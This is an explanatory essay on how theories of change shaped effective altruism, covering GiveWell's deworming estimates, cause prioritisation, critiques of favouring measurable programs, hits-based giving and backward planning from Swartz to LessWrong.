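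He also wrote that he did not understand the employment charities' "theory of change", which he explained as "the basic logic behind the intervention". He didn't know whether people were out of work because they couldn't write a résumé or handle an interview, or because they needed a trade, or whether it would be better just to give them the money. He found the logic of bed nets much clearer, since a treated net stops mosquitoes from biting a child and so prevents malaria.

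Hassenfeld put the phrase in quotation marks, as people often do with a borrowed term, but cited no evaluators. His questions resemble Weiss's rival explanations for unemployment. Weiss wanted data to decide between those explanations, whereas Hassenfeld took the confusion as a reason to give elsewhere.

The cost was the better reason. If a charity could show that its clients found work much more often than similar people did, a donor wouldn't need to know which lesson had helped. Hassenfeld's cost figures were rough, and a reader pointed out that GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life had risen from about $200 to about $1,000 in a year. But even if the true cost were another five times higher, $50,000 would save ten lives, or could instead help one to five New Yorkers support themselves.

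### Results before plans

GiveWell began by asking charities to prove that their programs worked. According to GiveWell's *Most Charities' Evidence*, the founders guessed that many charities would have no rigorous evidence but assumed that the most effective ones would. That assumption was wrong, because good studies are expensive and difficult, and academics had often done them instead. GiveWell therefore switched to looking first for programs with strong independent evidence, then for charities that carried them out well.

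Researchers and GiveWell test different parts of a charity's theory of change. Researchers establish that nets prevent malaria, and GiveWell checks that a charity delivers nets and would deliver more with more money. Mayne's contribution analysis also lets evaluators rely on existing research, but GiveWell seems to have arrived at this approach independently, after its first search failed.

Like evaluators, GiveWell was interested in what would have happened without a program, but it did not accept a plausible plan as a substitute for results. In these years it wanted the evidence first, whereas Brest, at the Hewlett Foundation, was willing to fund a promising theory while the evidence came in.

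Karnofsky (2012), in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, described GiveWell's approach from 2007 to 2011 as passive and focused on proven cost-effectiveness. It was passive in that GiveWell looked for good organisations and supported them with unrestricted donations, rather than designing a strategy for them to carry out. Cost-effectiveness counted as proven if a donor could be reasonably confident, from empirical evidence, that the money would improve lives at a good rate per dollar.

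By 2012 GiveWell had two top charities and did not expect to find more soon. Karnofsky gave several reasons. Only a few programs had strong evidence that applied widely, and most were in global health and nutrition. Governments usually delivered these programs, with help from a few large charities, which left little room for new charities. Most charities also ran many programs at once. When GiveWell asked how they would use more unrestricted money, they often asked in return what GiveWell wanted to fund.

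Karnofsky concluded that funders, more than charities, often decided what charities worked on. He thought GiveWell would give up too much potential good by either waiting for new candidates or moving into areas with weaker evidence, such as clean water and surgery. GiveWell had already begun to consider less proven opportunities, and ones where the funder would take a more active part. This work, called GiveWell Labs, later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving.

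One reader objected that some charities might run scattered programs only because donors demanded them, and might choose better if given the freedom. Karnofsky replied on GiveWell's blog that large charities seemed to have become good at raising money and carrying out donors' wishes, so they might lack the staff to set priorities themselves. He admitted that much of this was speculation, but GiveWell did know that few organisations focused on the programs it considered proven.

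This shift increased GiveWell's need for theories of change. A passive funder can rely on a charity's plan and an academic's trial, but a funder that designs its own strategy has to explain why it should work.

### Deworming

GiveWell wanted evidence that a program worked and an explanation of how it worked. It had both for bed nets, but for deworming it had a striking result without a clear explanation.

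In mass deworming, schools or health workers give every child drugs that kill parasitic worms. They don't test first, because testing costs more than treatment, which is about $0.50 per person. GiveWell's report *Combination Deworming* (2013, last updated 2025) bases the case for mass deworming mainly on the hope that children with fewer worms will earn more as adults. The table sets out the steps.

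| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Children take the drugs | In the main trial, about 75% did in the treatment schools and under 5% in the others |
| They carry fewer worms | Strong, from many trials |
| Their health improves | Thin. They gain about 0.1 kg on average, and other effects look small or doubtful |
| They attend more school or learn more | In the main trial, absence fell by about a quarter but test scores did not rise at first |
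| They earn more as adults | Almost entirely from one trial in Kenya |

The third row may understate the benefit to the sickest children. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of school health programs, reports general agreement among researchers that trials which treated only children with confirmed infections found large benefits. If one child in ten gained a kilogram and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.1 kg.

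The Kenyan trial began in 1998 in Busia, a farming district near Lake Victoria, with 75 primary schools and more than 32,000 pupils. Over 90% of the children had worms, and more than a third had moderate or heavy infections. The researchers listed the schools by area and size and put every third one in the same group, a method that GiveWell considers close to random assignment. The three groups of 25 schools began treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001, so pupils in the first two groups were assigned an average of 2.41 more years of treatment than pupils in the third.

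Ten years later, Baird, Hicks and colleagues (2015), in *Worms at Work*, followed up a sample of about 7,500 former pupils. Men from the early schools worked 17% more hours a week than men from the late ones. Women from the early schools were about a quarter more likely to have attended secondary school. Among people with wage jobs, those from the early schools earned over 20% more. But former pupils of the early schools were no taller, and a survey one or two years after treatment had found no gain in cognitive ability.

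*Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2020) added surveys at 15 and 20 years. Former pupils of the early schools spent 14% more on consumption and earned 13% more per hour. Their total earnings were 7% higher, a difference of $80 a year after adjusting for local prices. The standard error was $76, so chance could easily explain the difference. The evidence for higher consumption is stronger, but it also misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

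Nobody knows how the drugs could have had this effect. Schooling seems the obvious explanation, although the women gained more than the men in schooling, test scores and self-reported health, and less in income. Hamory and colleagues suggest that schooling may not have been enough for women, who had fewer job opportunities and did far more of the housework. The difference between the sexes may also be due to chance. Healthier classmates may also have helped each other find work, as older pupils from the early schools were more likely to have heard of a job through someone from primary school. The researchers say their analysis does not settle the question.

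SoGive's *Economic losers*, a review by another charity analysis group, calls the mechanism a "black box" and explains why it matters to donors. If dewormed children grow up to produce more, their extra earnings are a gain for the country. The gain is much smaller if they mainly get jobs that would have gone to other applicants, as can happen with graduates of job training when jobs are scarce. Mostly because of the applicants who might lose out, SoGive cut its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness to between 6 and 10 times that of cash transfers, compared with GiveWell's 12 to 19.

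### What to do with a result you doubt

GiveWell (2012) found the early earnings results counterintuitive, since it expected a few years of deworming to have a much smaller effect. It reanalysed the data and became more confident in the study, but still had many concerns. GiveWell had also cited a Ugandan study of test scores and a historical study of hookworm in the American South as supporting evidence, but it stopped relying on both after new data and a reanalysis weakened them.

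GiveWell discounted the Kenyan result rather than accepting it in full or dismissing it. It divided the measured benefit by roughly ten because other places had fewer worms, and by ten again out of caution, which left about 1% of the original figure (GiveWell 2017).

The most recent version of the caution discount that GiveWell has explained in detail dates from 2023. Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, starts from a guess that the treatment raised income by 1%. The surveys together suggest about 10.9%. GiveWell's best estimate after seeing them is 1.4%, which is 13% of the measured effect. The calculation is informal, but the numbers imply roughly this:

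1% + 0.04 × (10.9% − 1%) = 1.4%

The trial moved GiveWell's estimate only about 4% of the way from its first guess to the measured result, so the final estimate depends heavily on the first guess. If GiveWell had started at 3% and given the trial the same weight, it would have reached about 3.3%, and deworming would look more than twice as good.

The theory of change informs that first guess. Cohen explains that the guess rests partly on an analysis of the mechanisms by which deworming might raise income. If health and learning barely improve, a large effect on income is harder to believe, so weak evidence of health and learning gains lowers the estimated effect on income.

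GiveWell then takes off another 10% because the benefit may fade, a change it made after criticism from the Happier Lives Institute, another research group. The measured effect on earnings had fallen from one survey to the next, but the way researchers collected the data had also changed. Cohen gave equal weight to the possibilities that the decline was real and that it was noise. The lifetime benefit, in units of log income, was 0.115 if the effect is constant and 0.093 if it declines, averaging 0.104.

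GiveWell also adjusts separately for worm burden. Floods during the 1997–98 El Niño probably made infections in Busia unusually heavy, so GiveWell scales down the benefit in proportion to how many worms children elsewhere have, giving heavier infections more weight. This is sensible, but it assumes that half the worms means half the benefit. The Kenyan researchers found no significant difference in effects between more and less infected areas, although they had too little data to rule one out. It's hard to say how the benefit should change from place to place without knowing the mechanism.

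Deworming can still be worth funding after very large discounts because it is so cheap. For a child who would otherwise earn $1,000 a year as an adult, the raw trial result implies an extra $109 a year, which the 13% adjustment reduces to $14. In a place with a tenth of the worms, the gain falls to $1.40 a year, or about $50 over a 40-year career after the 10% reduction for fading. Treatment costs $0.50 a year, or $1.20 for 2.4 years. The benefit is worth less than $50 today because it arrives many years later, but a much smaller benefit would still justify the cost.

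The 13% is a judgment rather than a measurement, but stating it lets other people see how much GiveWell doubts the trial and dispute the figure. SoGive made its own calculation and concluded that GiveWell had allowed enough for the statistical uncertainty.

In a May 2025 grant decision, GiveWell (2025) said it no longer considered deworming a high-priority area and planned to stop supporting the programs in Kenya and in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, Pakistan. In Kenya, the share of children with intestinal worms had fallen from about 32% in 2012 to 6% by 2022, so further treatment would prevent fewer infections. GiveWell kept funding deworming in four Nigerian states, where worms were still fairly common.

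Even the first step in the chain can be uncertain. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reviews about $10 million in grants for experts who helped Indian states run their deworming days. Government figures showed coverage rising from about 55% to 80% of children. If the experts caused all of the rise, the grants were about 25 times as good as GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell's best guess was 8 times, because coverage might have improved anyway and nobody had paid for independent surveys at the start. GiveWell had trouble seeing why officials couldn't have done some of the work themselves. It again gave the clearer case of bed nets, which people lack because nobody has paid for them.

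### Comparing problems instead of programs

GiveWell Labs was willing to consider any problem, but it couldn't study every program that might help with each one, so it first needed a way to choose problems. From about 2013, Karnofsky and his colleagues compared causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, brought similar criteria to a wider audience in his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*.

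Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how few resources others already devote to it. Tractability is how much progress additional resources would bring. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford, proposed definitions that let people multiply the three together. The table applies these definitions to two invented problems. The world spends $100 million a year on Problem A and $10 billion on Problem B.

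| Factor | Measure | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Years of healthy life gained by solving 1% of the problem | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tractability | Share of the problem that 1% more resources would solve | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Neglectedness | Increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| Product | Years of healthy life per extra $1 million | 20,000 | 2,000 |

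Problem B is ten times as important as Problem A, but an extra million dollars does ten times as much good on Problem A because so few people work on it.

The logical framework couldn't make this kind of comparison because it took a project's goal as given. But the table contains no activities, outputs or interim outcomes, so it ranks the two problems without specifying what the million dollars would buy. This helps a funder decide which field to study or where to hire staff, since no funder can have a plan for every problem.

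Explaining where the 0.2% came from requires the missing plan. Suppose the best use of $1 million on Problem A is a campaign for a new law. The campaign has a 20% chance of success, officials have a 50% chance of enforcing the law if it passes, and an enforced law would solve 2% of the problem. Multiplying these gives 0.2%. These steps form a small theory of change, and enforcement is one of its assumptions. If the chance of enforcement is actually 10%, tractability falls to 0.04%, and Problem A's lead over Problem B shrinks from tenfold to twofold.

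Instead of writing out the steps, a researcher can look at how funding affected similar problems in the past. This works well for a disease much like one that doctors have already controlled, but less well for a problem with no close precedent. Calling such a problem "moderately tractable" still implies that some plan would work, even if nobody has written it down.

Neglectedness can also mislead anyone who ignores the plan for solving the problem. A problem may receive little money because funders have overlooked it, or because they looked and found nothing worth funding. Both cases get the same neglectedness score, and only the tractability estimate can separate them. This matters especially for Open Philanthropy's hits-based giving, which accepts many failures in the hope of a few very large successes. Under that approach, a low chance of success may not be a reason to reject a plan, but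 the funder still needs to know what would have to go right for it to succeed.

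## The charge that effective altruism favors what can be measured, 2013 to 2026

Bed nets have many trials behind them and only a few steps between the donation and the child who doesn't catch malaria. A campaign to make a government run better clinics has neither advantage. Critics of effective altruism argue that the movement's methods will lead it to choose the nets whichever of the two would do more good. Philosophers call this the institutional critique. It rests on four premises:

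1. Effective altruists fund what they can show to work.
2. This is easiest to show when the chain from money to result is short and other people's actions barely affect it.
3. Political and institutional change comes about through long chains that many groups share.
4. Such change could do at least as much good per dollar as the programs effective altruists fund.

If all four are true, effective altruists give too little to political change. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, traces an early version of this charge to a 2002 essay by Paul Gomberg on arguments for famine relief. Most well-known statements of it date from 2015, when MacAskill and the philosopher Peter Singer both published popular books on effective altruism.

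### What the critics argued

MacAskill's book describes helping an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. About one in 30 politically ambitious students on that degree course had become members of Parliament. MacAskill combined this rate with a conservative guess at the resources an average member controls, and valued the attempt at £8 million. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of the book, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan asked how anyone would do the same sum for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, since it would require a probability and a value for a world unlike any that has existed. On this account, effective altruists can support politics, but mostly the conventional kind, where someone can count past successes. Srinivasan added that the less certain the figures are, the more people have to rely on common sense, and the less effective altruism adds to what everyone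 else already does.

In *Effective altruism's political blind spot* (2015), the political scientist Emily Clough questioned the evidence for the short chains themselves. When a charity works alongside a state welfare program, a randomized trial can miss the charity's effects on state services. Suppose a charity opens clinics in half the villages of a district and hires nurses away from government clinics everywhere. Health improves by seven points in the villages with new clinics and falls by three in the others. A trial comparing the two groups shows a gain of ten points, but the average gain across the district is only two. Clough wanted donors to consider more kinds of evidence and to support groups that hold governments to account.

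In Boston Review's *Response to Effective Altruism*, Iason Gabriel warned that focusing on the greatest gain may lead to systematic neglect. For instance, a donor who always looks for the cheapest way to save a life might never help people who live far from a road.

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, is the critic most concerned with harm. His 2010 essay on aid, quoted in Pummer's *Risky Giving*, lists many possible side effects. Aid may strengthen corrupt officials, draw people away from livelihoods that support them, weaken public services or delay political reform. The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) reports that by 2024 Wenar was arguing that some of the programs effective altruists had long promoted might do more harm than good. Crary herself objects that effective altruists dismiss justice movements as ineffective without having the means to judge them. Her *Doing Good in an Age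 of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026) criticizes effective altruism's reliance on the assumptions of standard economics.

Clough and Wenar make the second premise harder for both sides to accept. If a bed net program also affects the health ministry, its causal chain is longer than it looks, and a trial of nets measures only part of it. GiveWell does look for such effects, and Pummer notes that it has considered whether people might use the nets for fishing and deplete fish stocks. But researchers can only check for side effects that someone has thought of, and even if someone thought of it, a gradual loss of pressure on a government to run decent clinics would be hard to detect.

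Pummer's main reply to Wenar concerns fairness. Exposing people to a risk is easier to justify if the same people are likely to benefit overall, and some research suggests that malaria control helps the economy of a whole region. This is a good answer to the worry that aid sacrifices some people for others, but it does less to settle how large the harms are.

### Does anything in the principles exclude politics?

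Berkey argues that the critique fails as an objection to effective altruism's principles. Those principles tell people to do whatever the evidence suggests will do the most good. If that turned out to be institutional reform, effective altruists should spend most of their money on it. Srinivasan concedes the point and says the principles might even support a revolution.

Berkey also points out that effective altruists already fund work with a small chance of an enormous benefit, such as preventing human extinction. Many critics of funding bed nets think that funding this work is misguided too. These critics need a reason to rank political reform above both bed nets and other work that is unlikely to succeed, and Berkey doubts that they have one. Reform also takes years, often against determined opposition, so it tends to help different people. Someone who gives up funding bed nets to pursue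 reform declines to help people who are poor now in the hope of helping others later. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Berkey compared the choice to that of a battlefield doctor, who should still treat the wounded instead of only protesting against the war.

Another philosopher, Alexander Dietz, argued that the principles of effective altruism are themselves flawed because they are too individualistic and neglect what people ought to do together. Suppose 100 donors have $10,000 each. If they all buy nets, each donation saves two lives, for a total of 200. A reform campaign would save 1,000 lives but needs the full $1 million. A donor who expects the others to buy nets would achieve nothing by joining the campaign alone, so each donor correctly buys nets, and together they save 800 fewer lives than they could have. Berkey (2019) replied in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional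 Critique of Effective Altruism* that this isn't what the other critics meant, since they seem to reject effective altruism's view of what individuals should do. The problem is still real for small donors, though not for a foundation that can give the whole $1 million itself.

Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, also concludes that the prevailing versions of the critique are mistaken. Berkey and Freiman seem to have the stronger argument about the principles. But people can apply a neutral principle with biased methods. Suppose analysts know the value of nets to within a factor of two, but the value of a new law only to within a factor of 100. If they mark down whatever they are unsure of, they will usually favor nets. Berkey accepts that effective altruists' public outreach often gives the impression that they prefer the safer option.

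If estimates of the value of uncertain work are usually too high, marking them down is a correction rather than a bias, and there is reason to think they are too high. *Hits-Based Giving*, the current account of how Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) chooses risky grants, says that the organization's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic.

### Accepting that most grants will fail

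Open Philanthropy had rejected the first premise by 2016. In a post on hits-based giving, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough, since a few enormous successes would make up for the failures.

Karnofsky argued that demanding strong evidence would rule out many of the best opportunities. Good evidence is expensive, so ideas backed by it have usually attracted other funders already, and no test can predict whether a policy campaign or basic research will succeed. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution in crop yields, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill. These examples show how large a hit can be, but they are little evidence of how often one occurs, because Karnofsky picked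 them from among the successes.

The post also confirmed part of what the critics suspected. Karnofsky feared that staff would avoid a grant if the case for it was too complicated to summarise for the public. So decision-makers used internal papers to approve grants, and other staff wrote the public explanations afterwards.

### When a 5 percent chance should win

Suppose a funder has $1 million. It can buy bed nets that have a 95% chance of saving 200 lives, or pay for a campaign that has a 5% chance of winning a law that would save 10,000.

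Nets: 0.95 × 200 = 190 lives

Campaign: 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 lives

A funder who wants to save the most lives on average should choose the campaign, although it will probably achieve nothing. This holds as long as the campaign's chance of success is above 1.9%.

Nobody observes the 5%. The staff might reach it by giving each of five successive steps, all of which must go right, a 55% chance. If the true figure for each step is 45%, the campaign's chance is 1.8% and the nets are slightly better. Few people can tell 45% from 55% when judging whether a minister will keep a promise. *How we think about charity evaluation*, from Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a wider range, in which a policy campaign's chance might be 1% or 0.001% and the value of the grant changes a thousandfold.

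Choosing among proposals makes this worse. Suppose 20 campaigns each have a true chance of 1%, and the staff's guesses range from 0.2% to 5%. A funder who picks the campaign with the highest guess will believe it has a 5% chance, even if the guesses are right on average. The funder must then count only the chance the money *adds*. If the law had a 4% chance without the campaign and has 5% with it, the grant adds one percentage point, or an expected 100 lives. A clumsy campaign may also set its cause back.

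Srinivasan had seen that people could use such calculations to justify what they already wanted to fund. If 10<sup>52</sup> people might live in the future, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated, then almost any chance of preventing extinction outweighs everything else a donor could do. With a number that large, being careful about the probability makes little difference to the result.

### Where the money went in 2025

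In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo for the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, Moore (2026) estimates that funders and fundraisers connected with effective altruism directed about $2 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounted for about $1 billion and GiveWell for $490 million. The shares below, which are Moore's rough figures, help show how much of the money goes to work that effective altruists can't measure.

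| Cause | All funders | Coefficient Giving | All except Coefficient Giving | All except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 70% | 40% |
| Global catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Climate change | 5% | (in other) | 10% | 20% |
| Other or unknown | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Catastrophic risks include pandemics and dangers from AI, and no trial can show that a grant prevented a disaster. Nearly a third of the money therefore went to causes whose final results nobody can measure, up from about a fifth in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization's giving to technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year, and that its early grants in the field felt "highly speculative". The first premise is now false as a description of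 the whole movement.

The charge is better supported for global poverty, which most of the critics were writing about. GiveWell directed roughly half of the $1 billion that went to global health, largely to programs that deliver treatments or supplies. The movement's riskier work also depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which by Moore's percentages supplied about five-sixths of the money for catastrophic risks.

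The balance may have moved back towards measurable programs in 2026. GiveWell had expected $175 million from Coefficient Giving that year, a little over 10% of the funder's planned giving. In July, Coefficient Giving raised the sum to $1 billion, which would be about 40% if the rest of the plan stayed the same. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a one-off surge and explains it mainly by the prospect of more money from other donors later. It also says that health programs can absorb extra money more readily than advocacy or research can, and that GiveWell's work has stronger feedback loops. Critics could fairly cite both reasons as evidence that measurable programs attract money partly because a funder in a hurry can expand them with some confidence.

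All of these figures are approximate. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco (2025) added up published grants and found what seemed to be a steady decline since 2022, but withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied missing data. The figures are also grouped by cause, not by method. A grant for catastrophic risks may pay for a laboratory, a training course or a lobbyist, so the table doesn't show what share went to political work.

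### Ignored, or funded on a good story?

Critics sometimes treat two complaints as one, though they need different evidence. The first is that effective altruists ignore work they can't measure, and the spending figures count against it. The second is that they fund such work based on a plausible story, a concern that becomes more pressing as they spend more.

Coefficient Giving has funded political work. It was the first major funder of the American YIMBY ("Yes In My Backyard") movement, which campaigns for laws that allow more housing, when earlier reform efforts had repeatedly failed. It credits the movement with helping to pass a California housing law, SB 79, and New York's largest zoning reform in 60 years. But it also says it won't fund a project unless it's sure what success would look like. That condition is easy for a zoning campaign to meet but may exclude a justice movement whose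 members work out their demands as they go, so a narrower version of Crary's complaint still holds.

Funders accused of relying on stories can point to several checks. Coefficient Giving's staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out. Founders Pledge uses what it calls "legal-style" reasoning for subjects such as war between great powers, where a grant is the first step in a long causal chain and there are few usable numbers. One researcher builds the case for a grant and others attack it. This should catch bad arguments, but it can't supply the missing evidence, and colleagues who share assumptions may all overlook the same weak step. Karnofsky acknowledged the danger of an intellectual bubble in 2016 but thought that trying too hard to avoid one would make Open Philanthropy miss some of its best grants.

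A later post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study of how often hits-based grants succeed and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. Coefficient Giving now describes several hits and a few disappointments out of more than 6,000 grants, which are too few examples to show the success rate. Grouping grants by their forecast chance of success and counting the successes would be more informative. Of 200 grants that staff gave a 5% chance, about ten should succeed if the forecasts are right, but only about two if the true chance is 1%. Coefficient Giving may make enough grants to try this.

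The final result of many grants is decades away, so the forecasts have to be about interim outcomes, some of which are much better guides than others. Coefficient Giving's grantees have won pledges from more than 2,700 companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Anyone can list the companies and check whether they kept their promises. Coefficient Giving's advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 also had early momentum, but governments never authorised most of the proposed funding.

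## Planning backward from the goal: Aaron Swartz, LessWrong and research groups, 2010 to 2022

Some effective altruists learned about theories of change from a blog post by Aaron Swartz, an American programmer and political activist, rather than from evaluators or foundations. In the post, *Theory of Change* (2010), Swartz argued that effective people are better than ineffective ones at working out what would lead to their goals.

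Swartz had gotten the phrase "theory of change" from nonprofits, and by then it was common in politics too. Mark Schmitt, who later wrote with Teles about evaluating advocacy, used it in The American Prospect in December 2007 to describe the Democratic presidential primary. Schmitt thought the candidates differed less in ideology than in how they expected change to happen. Hillary Clinton expected it to come through hard work, Barack Obama through appeals to unity, and John Edwards through confronting the powerful.

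Schmitt knew that the term came from the evaluation of charitable projects. Swartz cited no evaluators, and he told a reader who asked for recommendations that he hadn't found most books on the subject particularly helpful. The Aspen roundtable was already teaching backward mapping, but nothing in the post indicates that Swartz had learned the method there.

### How to cut the defense budget

Suppose someone wants the United States to spend less on defense. Most people, Swartz wrote, start with what they already know how to do. A blogger writes a post, an author writes a book and an academic publishes papers. He called this a "theory of action". (Funnell and Rogers use the same term differently, for what a program does to set off a change.)

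A theory of change starts from the goal and keeps asking, "Concretely, how does one achieve that?" Swartz's answers run roughly as follows:

1. The defense budget shrinks if Congress passes a budget with less money for defense.
2. For that, majorities in the House and Senate have to vote for it, and the president has to sign it.
3. Politicians might support cuts because they think cuts are right, because cuts would help them get reelected, or because of peer pressure.
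4. To think cuts are right, they need to see how cuts would advance beliefs they already hold.
5. They won't listen to a stranger, so the argument has to come from people they trust.
6. The campaigner therefore has to find out who those people are and how to persuade them.

The blogger might still end up writing something, but for a retired general whom the committee chair respects instead of for friends on Facebook.

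Swartz had been looking for plans like this for some time. In a 2008 post, *A Theory of Change*, he complained that campaign groups could name the first steps, such as writing to a newspaper, and the last ones, such as stopping global warming, but seemed to expect a miracle in between. Four years later, Vogel's interviewees in foreign aid complained of a similar "missing middle".

The defense example and Swartz's other example, about making a book a bestseller, both stop before they reach anything a campaigner could do this week. One reader, Seth Finkelstein, pointed out that the chain might lead back to something nobody knows how to do. Finding that out is still useful to someone who can choose another goal, but working backward doesn't guarantee a plan.

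The example also skips over a choice among three possible motives at the third step, where Swartz followed the first because it was the most standard. If each of five questions has three plausible answers, there are 243 possible routes. Choosing among them requires evidence about what moves politicians, which asking "how?" again doesn't provide.

### Backchaining

On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, people called this kind of planning "backchaining". The term also refers to a technique in AI planning, though the forum's discussion drew mainly on chess and war. One reply cited Swartz's post as evidence that the method could work for distant goals. Backchaining therefore seems to have reached the forum separately, and readers noticed the resemblance later.

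The case against backchaining began with an analogy to chess. At the start of a game there are too many possible checkmates to pick one and plan back from it, so good players build a general advantage, such as extra pieces or a safer king, until the end is close enough to plan. Someone with a distant goal might likewise do better to acquire money, skills and allies that would be useful under many plans. Cutting the defense budget, for instance, is presumably a means to something else, perhaps fewer wars, and an organisation built to cut it may struggle to switch if a better means turns up.

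Before the Second World War, Japanese naval planners expected a single decisive battle with the American fleet and worked backward from it to decide which types of ships to build. They assigned submarines to wear down enemy warships, and neglected both attacks on American merchant shipping and the defence of their own. Some forum users blamed backchaining from too distant a goal. Others replied that the mistake was to consider only one way the war might end. The reply seems right, since planners who had listed several ways to lose would probably have thought about running out of supplies. But America's industrial advantage was so large that the example is weak evidence either way.

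Planning from both ends can also require much less searching than working only backward. Suppose ten steps separate a campaigner from the goal, with three options at each step in either direction. Searching from one end could mean checking 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, routes. Searching five steps from each end and looking for a place where the routes meet involves only 3<sup>5</sup> + 3<sup>5</sup>, or 486. Politics isn't this tidy, but the blogger has good reason to list what a blogger can do while also asking what Congress would need. Swartz's "theory of action" is a poor plan by itself but useful when combined with planning backward from the goal.

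LessWrong users later warned about "fake backchaining", in which someone picks an action, thinks of a way it might do good, and then presents the reasoning in reverse, as if they had started from the goal. On paper this can look exactly like a real plan. One ranking put it below following one's curiosity, because curious people keep learning, while people with a fake plan resist changing it. Aid officials had done much the same thing decades earlier when they filled in a logframe after designing their project.

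Introductions for newcomers drew on both traditions. Siegmann's (2022) *Collection of resources/reading about (constructing) theories of change*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, included Swartz's post, the LessWrong discussion of backchaining, and guidelines from Hivos, the Dutch funder. Siegmann was less excited by the older literature than expected, and thought the best way to learn was probably to try constructing a theory of change and get feedback from people who were very good at it. Someone who had helped write a theory of change for the Hewlett Foundation's arts grants wrote another introduction, acknowledging that the tool began in evaluation but recommending it mainly for designing strategy.

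### Should research groups draw diagrams?

Drawing a theory of change is harder for a research group than for a charity that hands out bed nets, because research helps only if other people read it and then act differently. In July 2020 Michael Aird, who had recently left the research group Convergence Analysis, posted *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams?* (2020) on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name MichaelA. He also asked whether they should, and could point to only two public diagrams, from Convergence and the Happier Lives Institute. By December, with readers' help, he knew of six.

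The Happier Lives Institute looks for the best ways to make people happier, judged by what they report about their own lives. In the summer of 2019, its director, the philosopher Michael Plant, attended a training program run by Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. The institute's *HLI has hatched* describes how the team then considered other kinds of organisation, including a think tank on mental health policy and a mass-media campaign. They decided to do research for people choosing where to put money and effort, which was close to their earlier plan.

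*Nailing the basics* (Alexander, 2023) describes a diagram that appears to be the institute's, though it doesn't name the charity. The diagram runs from a research agenda, through communicating the findings to individuals and key organisations, to money moved, new projects and new hires, and finally to happier lives. Alexander, who worked at Charity Entrepreneurship, considered this much better than the plan many research groups seem to have in mind, which is to review the literature, find something useful and publish it. But the diagram left out what happens after an organisation receives the research. People there have to understand it, value it and use it to change a policy, and any of these steps could fail.

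Plant told Aird that drawing the diagram had been painful but very useful. Without it, he thought, the plan would have been less thoughtful and each member of the team would have had a different one in mind. Drawing it also led the team to survey the people they hoped to influence, asking what worried them about measures of happiness and what new information would make them more likely to use such measures. The answers became the basis of the research agenda. *Update from the Happier Lives Institute* (Donaldson and Plant, 2020) describes the 2020 projects, including work on whether such measures are reliable and whether one person's extra point on a ten-point scale means the same as another's.

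This is the founder's own account, but it describes a specific decision that changed. The institute did later influence GiveWell, but its criticism of the deworming estimate was about whether income gains fade, not how to measure happiness.

Convergence's diagram had no arrows because, the group explained, drawing all the connections would have cluttered the page. Without arrows, though, a reader can't tell which activity should produce which result. Aird still found the diagram useful. Convergence wanted to improve humanity's long-term future, which nobody can measure directly, and the diagram helped the group choose earlier results that it could try to measure. The group later relaunched to study AI scenarios and governance, and *Announcing Convergence Analysis* promised a report on its theory of change.

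### Planning for people who already plan

Max Daniel, replying to Aird, thought nearly every organisation should plan its strategy explicitly and usually publish the result. He expected the main benefit to come from the thinking, and wanted plans made public largely because leaders would then put more effort into them. He had seen organisations try to measure a program's effect years after it began, without having recorded how participants were doing at the start. Others had designed programs for people like themselves and noticed only later that some participants were quite different. Daniel saw good planning as a "glorified checklist" for catching such problems before it is too late.

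Lukas Gloor, drawing on experience at a small research organisation, disagreed. He thought such groups should hire people who are good at setting priorities and who consider the path to impact in every decision. In his view, writing a theory of change would be tedious for these people, because they would be recording what they already knew in a form too simple to be useful. He preferred to have one person write up possible improvements and the core staff discuss the hardest questions. He accepted that a written theory might help a larger organisation, or one whose staff didn't agree on its aims.

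Gloor's own experience partly counts against his view. He had once scored how useful various assets, such as money, influence and contacts, would be in futures where different kinds of work turned out to matter most. A colleague helped turn the scores into a chart weighted by probability. The exercise sharpened his objections to his organisation's strategy, and major changes in 2017 strongly reflected his conclusions. He was already good at setting priorities, yet this explicit strategic analysis, though not a theory of change diagram, helped him see something he hadn't fully worked out.

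The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt warned that people's best written explanation of a plan can be cruder than their actual understanding of it. If they follow the written version, they make worse decisions, and if they don't, publishing it misleads everyone else. He still favoured plenty of explicit discussion, as long as nobody had to reach an answer.

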